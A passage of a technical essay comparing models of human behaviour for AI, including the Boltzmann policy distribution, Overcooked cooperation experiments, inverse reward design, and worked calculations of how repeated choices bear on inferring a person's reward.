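Self-play and the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning when it used the transformer, and worse when it inferred z explicitly. In each layout, Laidlaw and Dragan show a state in which a player repeatedly takes the same suboptimal action. The policy distribution comes to predict that action, while the Boltzmann model keeps predicting a different one.

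Laidlaw and Dragan point out a problem with these scores. Most of the recorded actions are "stay", meaning the player does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. They demonstrated this by training a transformer on policies drawn from the base measure alone, with no information about reward. This model rivalled both behaviour cloning and the policy distribution on the full data.

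When they removed the "stay" actions, the model without reward did poorly, which suggests that knowing the reward does help predict what people do when they act. The Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. Those two had similar cross-entropy, though the policy distribution's most likely prediction was right slightly less often. This comparison is better evidence for the policy distribution than the headline one, and it makes the Boltzmann model look less bad.

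The comparison with behaviour cloning also varies two things at once. The cloned model was trained on human data but didn't use earlier actions in the episode, whereas the policy distribution used no human data but could adapt to the player. Laidlaw and Dragan tried updating a cloned model during the episode, starting from a random network, but it generally did worse than the policy distribution. They didn't report a model with both human training data and memory, which would be a stronger baseline.

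### Cooperating with a simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan next tested whether better predictions make a robot a better teammate. They trained robot cooks with partners drawn from different human models and paired each cook with a "human proxy", a policy cloned from held-out recordings. They averaged the results over 1,000 episodes for each arrangement of starting positions. No real people played in this experiment, but Carroll and colleagues had found that scores with such a proxy correlated well with scores with people.

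Cooks trained with the usual Boltzmann model tended to do badly. Cooks trained with the policy distribution did consistently better in all three layouts, and came close to cooks trained with a behaviour-cloned partner. They sometimes did worse than those cooks, as in Forced Coordination, and Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that the lower accuracy on actions other than "stay" may explain this.

Letting the cook remember its partner's actions made little difference, even though memory should help it adapt to that partner's habits, which is the main advantage the policy distribution offers. Laidlaw and Dragan think this may be because policies with memory are hard to train, since their first attempts failed and they had to use the internal state of a network already trained for prediction. The proxy may also be partly responsible. It has no memory and imitates the pooled behaviour of many players,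 so if one player always goes left and another always goes right, it goes left about half the time. This gives the cook less of a personal habit to learn.

### Later models of consistent error

The policy distribution hasn't replaced the usual model. In 2026, Pitis still described the Boltzmann rule over Q-values as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. He cited Laidlaw and Dragan's work as an application of this rule, although they present the policy distribution as an alternative to it.

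Work on human–AI cooperation now often uses a random vector to select a policy, but usually without the Boltzmann weighting. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) samples partners from a generative model and trains a cooperative agent with them. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) fits such a model to games between simulated agents and draws the vector from a standard normal distribution, as Laidlaw and Dragan do. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the agent also works out its partner's type during play and adapts to it, and the researchers report state-of-the-art results with real people in Overcooked. These results support the idea of a distribution over policies, but they don't test whether a policy's probability grows exponentially with its expected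 return, because the partners are learned from gameplay data.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the most detailed later comparison of human models. It recorded five people building houses in Minecraft over 18 episodes, half of them with a human assistant, and compared eight models of the builder, none of which was the Boltzmann policy distribution. The table shows four of these models. The second column gives the cross-entropy for people building alone, and the third shows how much of the house was complete after ten minutes.

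| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy | House complete |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, approximating the Boltzmann model | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-based, using the AlphaZero algorithm | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Actual people | – | 80% |

The game has over 20,000 possible actions, so guessing uniformly among 20,000 would score about 9.9 if the figures use natural logarithms. The approximate Boltzmann model did worse because it assigned very low probabilities to actions people often took. Both reward-based models also built far faster than people did.

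The best predictors were cloned models, and those with memory predicted people better than those without. The researchers note that a cloned model with memory can implicitly represent a mixture of human policies, such as the policies of more and less skilled players. These results support Laidlaw and Dragan's claim that past actions carry information about later ones, but they also suggest that a little human data can provide that information without a Boltzmann assumption.

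Other researchers keep the Boltzmann rule for single choices and add a specific source of error. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), β depends on the state, so a person can be more careful at some junctions than at others. But if β is above zero, the model still predicts that she will take the better route more than half the time, and her earlier choices don't change the prediction. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) attributes errors to a limit on how much planning a person does. On simulated data that followed this assumption, the model recovered the limits almost perfectly and predicted actions better than a Boltzmann model, whose fitted β hardly varied with how much people planned.

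An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes mixing a habitual default policy with a Boltzmann policy. Because the default reflects social norms, the mixture would capture common habits more easily than one walker's attachment to a longer route.

People can also be consistent in what they overlook. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry a knife and reliably keeps it away from the stove but not from bystanders. They give each feature of the reward its own β. A value of zero for the distance to bystanders means the person ignores it in every demonstration. The robot works out which features the person has neglected, discards what it inferred about them, and asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in those features. In simulations, this improved on ordinary active preference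 learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. Unlike the policy distribution, this approach identifies why the person errs, but it needs the right list of features in advance.

### Inverse reward design

An earlier model already treated people as choosing among policies, though indirectly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, study an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. She tests the robot in a training environment and settles on a reward that makes it behave well there. That reward is a proxy for what she wants, and it may fail in places she didn't think of. The learner therefore treats it as evidence about her true reward. If r̃ is the proxy and π(r̃) the policy the robot follows in training when it pursues r̃, she chooses with probability

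P(r̃) ∝ exp(β × J(π(r̃))),

where J is the expected return under her true reward. If several proxies produce the same policy, that policy receives their combined probability. The set of proxies she might have written therefore has the same role as a base measure.

Suppose the training map contains only dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The engineer forgot about lava, so her proxy gives it a reward of 0. Consider two candidates for her true reward that differ only in the reward for lava, which is 0 in one and −10 in the other. No policy encounters lava in training, so every proxy has the same expected return under both candidates, and her choice of proxy is equally likely under each. The learner's belief about lava therefore stays the same as its prior, whereas a robot that took her proxy literally would drive across the lava.

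The normalising constant is again hard to compute. For each candidate true reward, the learner has to sum over all the proxies the engineer could have written, and solve a planning problem to find the policy for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other, taken from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories. This amounts to running the robot on the proxy in training and treating the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations from the engineer, where β is larger the better a designer she is assumed to be.

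Uncertainty about lava protects the robot only if it plans cautiously. If the prior makes +10 and −10 equally likely, the average reward for lava is 0 and a robot that maximises expected reward will still cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample from its beliefs. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold.

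They tested the method in simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In another, two sensors agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot received only 50 noisy measurements of each cell, with no indicator for lava. The method entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. Both did worse when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The inference method did worse because it considered only linear rewards, while the training behaviour it had to explain now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not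 a linear function of the measurements. It therefore had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the same model of the designer, but its only requirements for the true reward are that the learner has a prior over it and can approximate the posterior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops the model of how the designer chose and trains a policy against a set of possible proxies that all correlate well enough with the true reward.

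Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test their model on real designers, and they name its treatment of errors as a limitation. The model assumes that a designer's errors are independent, so it has the same problem with a forgetful engineer as the action model has with a walker's habits. If the engineer wrote a proxy for each of five environments and overlooked the same hazard every time, a learner that combined the proxies would treat her one oversight as five separate pieces of evidence.

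## What a policy-level model implies about a person's reward

Laidlaw and Dragan expected their policy distribution to improve reward inference as well as prediction. They argue that if a model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from their behaviour either, so a model that predicts better should also infer better. They left testing this to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test since.

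Better prediction of a person's behaviour doesn't guarantee better inference of their reward, although it is reasonable to expect it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan while also inferring their rewards. One version predicted 72% of an optimal planner's moves on new maps, while the other versions predicted at most 64%. But a robot that pursued the reward this version inferred earned only 3% of the maximum. The network had presumably learned a wrong way of planning and a wrong reward that together fitted the behaviour.

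Without experiments, the policy model's definition is the best guide to what the model implies about a person's reward. The calculations below are derived from that definition.

### Four walks by the same route

Suppose a walker has two routes to work and takes the same one four days in a row. A learner considers two candidate rewards. The repeated route is better by 1 under the first and worse by 1 under the second.

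In the action model with β = 1, each walk multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by e, or about 2.7, so four walks give odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

In the policy model, let p be the probability with which her policy takes the repeated route. With a uniform base measure, the density of p is proportional to eᵖ under the first candidate and e⁻ᵖ under the second. The probability of four such walks is the average of p⁴:

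∫ p⁴eᵖ dp / ∫ eᵖ dp = 0.465 / 1.718 = 0.27 under the first candidate,

∫ p⁴e⁻ᵖ dp / ∫ e⁻ᵖ dp = 0.088 / 0.632 = 0.14 under the second.

The odds are only 1.9 to 1. Her first walk suggests that her policy favours this route, which makes the next three walks unsurprising whether or not the route is good for her.

This calculation counts the return of a single day. If J is the sum over the four days, always taking the worse route lowers J by 4, the densities become proportional to e⁴ᵖ and e⁻⁴ᵖ, and the odds rise to 13 to 1. If the walks go on forever and γ is 0.9, it lowers J by 10 and the odds are 300 to 1, higher than under the action model. So the policy model can give either weaker or stronger odds than the action model, depending on β times the return she would lose by always taking the worse route.

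The comparison is fairer with a stake of about 3.2, because the first walk then leads to the same conclusion under both models.

| Model | Odds after one walk | After four walks | After unlimited walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, β = 1 | 2.7 | 55 | No limit |
| Policy, stake 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Policy, stake 3.2 | 2.7 | 8 | 25 |
| Policy, stake 4 | 3.3 | 13 | 55 |
| Policy, stake 10 | 9 | 300 | 22,000 |

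The choice of model can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the repeated route is longer, and the learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is worse for her. After four walks, a learner using the action model puts the odds at 6 to 1 that the route is better. A learner using the policy model with a stake of 1 still puts the odds at 4.6 to 1 that it is worse. A robot that plans her journeys would take the longer route under the action model and the shorter route under the policy model.

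The base measure also affects the result. The policy model has the same problem with near-duplicate options that Pitis describes for the Boltzmann rule. If an analyst lists the repeated route as two routes, one along each pavement, and weights all policies over the three options equally, the odds at a stake of 1 fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

### Watching one person forever

The last column of the table has a simple explanation. In the policy model, the person makes one choice, which is her policy. Watching her for longer tells the learner more about which policy she chose, but it doesn't make her choose again. Once the learner knows the policy π exactly, Bayes' theorem gives

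P(r given π) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × J(π)) / Z(r),

where J is computed with the candidate reward r, and Z(r) is the average of exp(β × J) over all policies, weighted by the base measure. The constant Z(r) makes the densities of all policies under r add up to 1.

For the two routes, the odds in favour of the first candidate are then exp(stake × (2p − 1)). If she always takes the same route and the stake is 1, the odds are 2.7. Unlimited observation therefore provides the same amount of evidence as one walk does under the action model.

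If rewards depend only on the state and action, unlimited data in the Q* version of the action model leave only the true reward and those that differ from it by potential shaping. In the policy model, every reward gives every policy some density, so one person's data can't rule out any reward, and the learner's prior still matters however long the learner watches.

This protects only a learner that tracks its uncertainty. If she always takes one route, the likelihood keeps rising as the assumed advantage of that route grows, so the best-fitting advantage is infinite in both models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with maximum-likelihood methods in general, which tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't optimal.

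Observing more people helps, because each person draws a policy separately. Suppose many walkers share the reward under which one route is worse by 1, and the stake is 1. Watching one walker forever adds an average of 0.16 to the log odds in favour of the true reward. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 28 people, whereas under the action model, about ten walks by one person would be enough.

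Observing the person in a second environment helps infer her reward if she chooses a new policy there, but it helps less if she carries over her habits. The policy distribution doesn't specify which happens, because it describes only one environment at a time.

### What many people would reveal

With enough people, the learner could estimate the whole distribution over policies. Dividing its density by the base measure and taking the logarithm gives β × J(π) minus a constant. If β is known, the learner can then calculate the difference in J between any two policies.

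Two rewards would still be indistinguishable if their difference gives every policy the same expected return. Every action in a reachable state must then be equally good under that difference, which happens only when the difference is potential shaping. So unlimited data from many people in the policy model leave the same ambiguity as unlimited data from one person in the Q* version of the action model.

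The ambiguity is the same, so it can be resolved in the same way, by using two environments that differ enough to meet Cao and colleagues' condition, provided that the learner knows the distribution over policies in both.

All of this assumes that the people have the same reward. If some of them like the longer route and others take it out of habit, pooling their choices gives the learner an average that may not match anyone's reward.

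### Choices in rarely visited states

Kim and colleagues write expected return, J, as a sum over states and actions, with each reward multiplied by how often that state and action occur under the policy. Rare situations therefore contribute little to J, so they have little effect on the probability that the policy model assigns to a policy.

Suppose a person's policy shifts a small probability δ from action b to action a in state s. By the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, her expected return changes by approximately

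δ × (expected discounted visits to s) × (Qπ(s, a) − Qπ(s, b)).

The strength of her preference for the better action is β times this change. Her effective rationality coefficient in a state is therefore roughly β times the number of visits she expects to make there, whereas in the action model it is β in every state.

For example, suppose the walker's usual bridge is shut on one day in 100, and she must then choose between two detours whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 and J measured per day, her choice changes J by 0.01. The policy model predicts that she takes the worse detour almost 50% of the time, compared with 27% in the action model. Even if the learner watched every closure forever, the odds that she takes the better detour would never exceed 1.01 to 1.

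This is plausible for habits that people correct through practice, since they have more chances to notice an error they make every day than one they make once a year. But it's less plausible for decisions such as buying a house, which people make rarely and usually think about carefully. The policy model gives such a decision much weight only if its stakes are large enough to make up for its rarity.

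### Why more states mean less evidence

The same weighting causes problems in large tasks. Suppose each walk in a town passes one of n equally likely junctions, where the walker chooses between a main road and a lane. One candidate reward makes the main road better by 1 at every junction, and the other makes the lane better by 1. J is the average reward per walk, β is 10, and the base measure treats the junctions as independent.

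The density is then a product of one factor per junction, each with a stake of 10/n. The last column of the table gives the typical odds in favour of the true reward for a learner that knows the walker's entire policy. It is calculated from the average log odds.

| Junctions | Chance of taking the better street | Typical odds for the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3,000 to 1 |
| 10 | 58% | 5 to 1 |
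| 100 | 51% | 1.2 to 1 |

With 100 junctions, the total evidence about whether she likes main roads falls, because each junction receives only a hundredth of the visits and the evidence from a junction is roughly proportional to the square of its stake.

This probably helps explain why Laidlaw and Dragan needed a β as high as 10 to avoid returns near zero. Their Overcooked experiments used γ = 0.99, so the expected discounted visits total 100 across all states. If these were spread equally over 10,000 independent states, the effective coefficient in each would be 0.1. But their neural network shares weights between states, so it probably behaves as if it made far fewer independent choices.

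A different base measure would avoid the problem. If the walker had a single tendency p towards main roads and applied it at every junction, every row of the table would match the first. That assumption is arguably closer to how people behave, but the modeller would have to know in advance which choices share a tendency.

### The normalising constant

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) gives a general formula for inferring a reward when the person's policy is unknown. For each candidate reward, the learner averages the probability of the observed actions over the policies a person with that reward might follow, then multiplies by the reward's prior probability. The policy-level model is a special case in which the average weights each policy by exp(β × J(π)) / Z(r) relative to the base measure.

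Laidlaw and Dragan can ignore Z(r) when they predict behaviour because they hold the reward fixed, which makes Z(r) the same for every policy. A learner comparing rewards has to include Z(r), which changes with the reward. In the two-route case with a stake of 1, Z is 1.72 if the repeated route is better and 0.63 if it is worse. Leaving Z out would change the odds after four walks from 1.9 to 5.3. It would also favour rewards that make every policy good, because adding the same amount to every reward raises exp(β × J) for all policies without changing behaviour.

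The action model also has normalising constants, but each is a sum over the few actions available in one state. Z(r) is an average over every possible policy, and the learner must compute it again for each candidate reward. Estimating Z(r) by randomly sampling policies from the base measure works badly in large tasks, because most sampled policies are poor and the average depends mainly on a few very good ones.

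Laidlaw and Dragan's policy network maximises the average of β × J(π) minus the discriminator's score. At the exact optimum, this average equals log Z(r), so a learner could estimate the constant for each candidate reward by training a separate policy distribution for it.

This would take a lot of computation, since their settings for Overcooked imply about 50 million steps of simulated play per training run. The estimates would also have to be accurate, because an error of 1 in log Z(r) multiplies the odds by 2.7, the most that any amount of watching can multiply them by when the stake is 1.

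### Scoring whole policies without the constant

An older method avoids averaging over policies for each reward. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) calls the Boltzmann form awkward and hard to justify. Its method starts instead with a prior over how far the person's policy falls short of the best one. For each possible shortfall, it spreads probability evenly over the candidate rewards under which her policy falls short by no more than that amount.

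Suppose the walker always takes the same route, and the shortfall has an exponential prior with an average of 1. The shortfall has a 63% chance of being below 1, in which case only the candidate under which her route is better remains. In the other 37% of cases, both candidates remain and are equally likely. The odds are therefore 4.4 to 1 in favor of the candidate under which her route is better, so this learner also stays uncertain however long it watches. In simulations on a five-state chain, the method consistently beat imitation when demonstrations were long.

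Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf measure the shortfall in the state where it is largest, so rare states count fully. A drawback of their method is that it normalises over rewards. How likely a person is to follow a policy under one reward therefore depends on which other rewards the learner is considering, even though the person knows nothing about which ones those are.

Instead of using probabilities, Kim and colleagues assume that the learner knows an upper bound on how much each person's policy loses, and they keep every reward that satisfies all the bounds. For example, suppose one person always takes the longer route and loses at most 0.5 per day, while another always takes the shorter route and loses at most 0.2. Then the longer route is at most 0.5 worse than the shorter one and at most 0.2 better.

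Adding people never enlarges the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks when a new person spends enough time, relative to the bound on her loss, on actions nobody had tried before. They also show that the set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if nobody in the data is close to optimal, as long as the imperfect policies together rule out the wrong rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses similar bounds, but they apply in every state, and it also requires one perfect expert.

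The weak point of this approach is that setting the bounds requires knowing how badly people are doing before learning what they want. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every bound, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

### Other explanations of consistent error

Economists often explain repeated choices with a mixed logit model. Each person has her own values, drawn once from a population distribution, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule given those values. The probability of her choices is an average over the values she might have, just as the policy model averages over policies. But in the policy model, a pattern that persists across her choices may come from a mistake rather than from her preferences, as it does in the mixed logit model.

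The policy model and the mixed logit model can be very hard to tell apart by their predictions. Suppose that across the population, the longer route's value relative to the shorter one is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. With β = 1, the mixed logit model gives a new walker a 35% chance of taking the longer route, and an 82% chance once she has taken it four times. The policy model with a stake of 1 gives 42% and 81%. After those four walks, the mixed logit estimate is that the longer route is worth about 1.9 more to her than the shorter one, whereas the policy model gives nearly the same prediction if we assume it is worth 1 less.

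Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's population model is close to a mixed logit for sequences of choices, because it gives each demonstrator their own reward and β. In simulations where the rewards differed, it recovered better policies than a method that assumed a common reward, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks.

The state-dependent β of *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* offers another explanation, but it makes the reward harder to identify. The model multiplies the reward in each state by β(s), so a learner with data from only one person can't separate the reward from the person's carefulness. The paper's remedy is to observe several people who share a reward but differ in β(s).

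Even when people share a reward, their choices aren't enough to separate it from β. If everyone's β in a state doubles and the reward there halves, the product of the two stays the same for each person. The paper limits this ambiguity by making both β and the reward weighted sums of the same features, so its estimates depend on whether those features are right. It reports that the method recovered the true parameters in a simple grid world. Its planned experiments with data from 88 Overcooked players, including a comparison with the policy distribution, were never run.

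Consistent errors may also come from a bias that affects all of a person's planning. Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. Their simulated people included short-sighted planners, people who overestimated or underestimated risks, and people who gave in to nearby temptations. They trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward into a policy, assuming that a person plans the same way on similar maps. One version of the method was given the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, while the other was given none but started with a network that planned optimally.

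The table shows how much reward a robot earned by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

| Assumption about the person | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67% |
| Boltzmann | 80% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 90% |

Learning the bias helped, but the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. When the person was optimal, the two learning methods earned 87–89%, while a method with an exact model of her planning earned 98%. The version without the optimal starting point, which had predicted behaviour so well, averaged only 3%.

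Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that treating a systematic bias as Boltzmann noise could give the learner a worse estimate of the reward than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Modelling the right type of bias usually helped a lot, even when the learner assumed the wrong strength.

A person's biased choices can reveal more about their reward than perfectly rational ones, if the bias is modelled correctly. In one driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those preferences. Short-sighted drivers overtook if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so their behaviour revealed their preferences.

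The policy model can't be used to exploit biases in this way, because it represents a consistent error as a random draw and doesn't explain why the person makes it. It is most useful when there is good reason to think that errors persist but their cause is unknown. If the cause is known, modelling it directly should be better.

### Habit or preference

One objection to the policy model is that a consistent habit may reflect a real preference. A person may always take the longer route because it goes past a park. People tend to choose what they like repeatedly, so a model that discounts repetition may underuse some of the best evidence about what they want.

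Experiments with real people can't easily settle this. Chan et al. point out that nobody has direct access to a person's true reward. Researchers could ask her, but her answers may be biased too, and researchers would need to know how they are biased to correct them. This is one reason both Chan et al. and Shah et al. tested their methods on simulated people.

The best reply is that the policy model doesn't assume habits are mistakes. Under it, four walks along the same route are still evidence that the route is better, and stronger evidence when the stake is higher, but the fourth walk is less informative than the first. This discount seems right for someone who settled on a route years ago and hasn't thought about it since, but wrong for someone who reconsiders every morning, and a person's walks alone may not show which she is.

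In practice, the models often differ in how willing a robot should be to ask. Suppose the two candidates start out equally likely and taking the wrong route lowers her reward by 1. Under both models, the robot should take her usual route if it has to guess. Under the action model, guessing has an expected loss of 0.02, so asking is hardly worth the interruption. Under the policy model with a stake of 1, the expected loss is 0.34. If she can answer reliably, the robot should ask her whenever the question would lower her reward by less than that.
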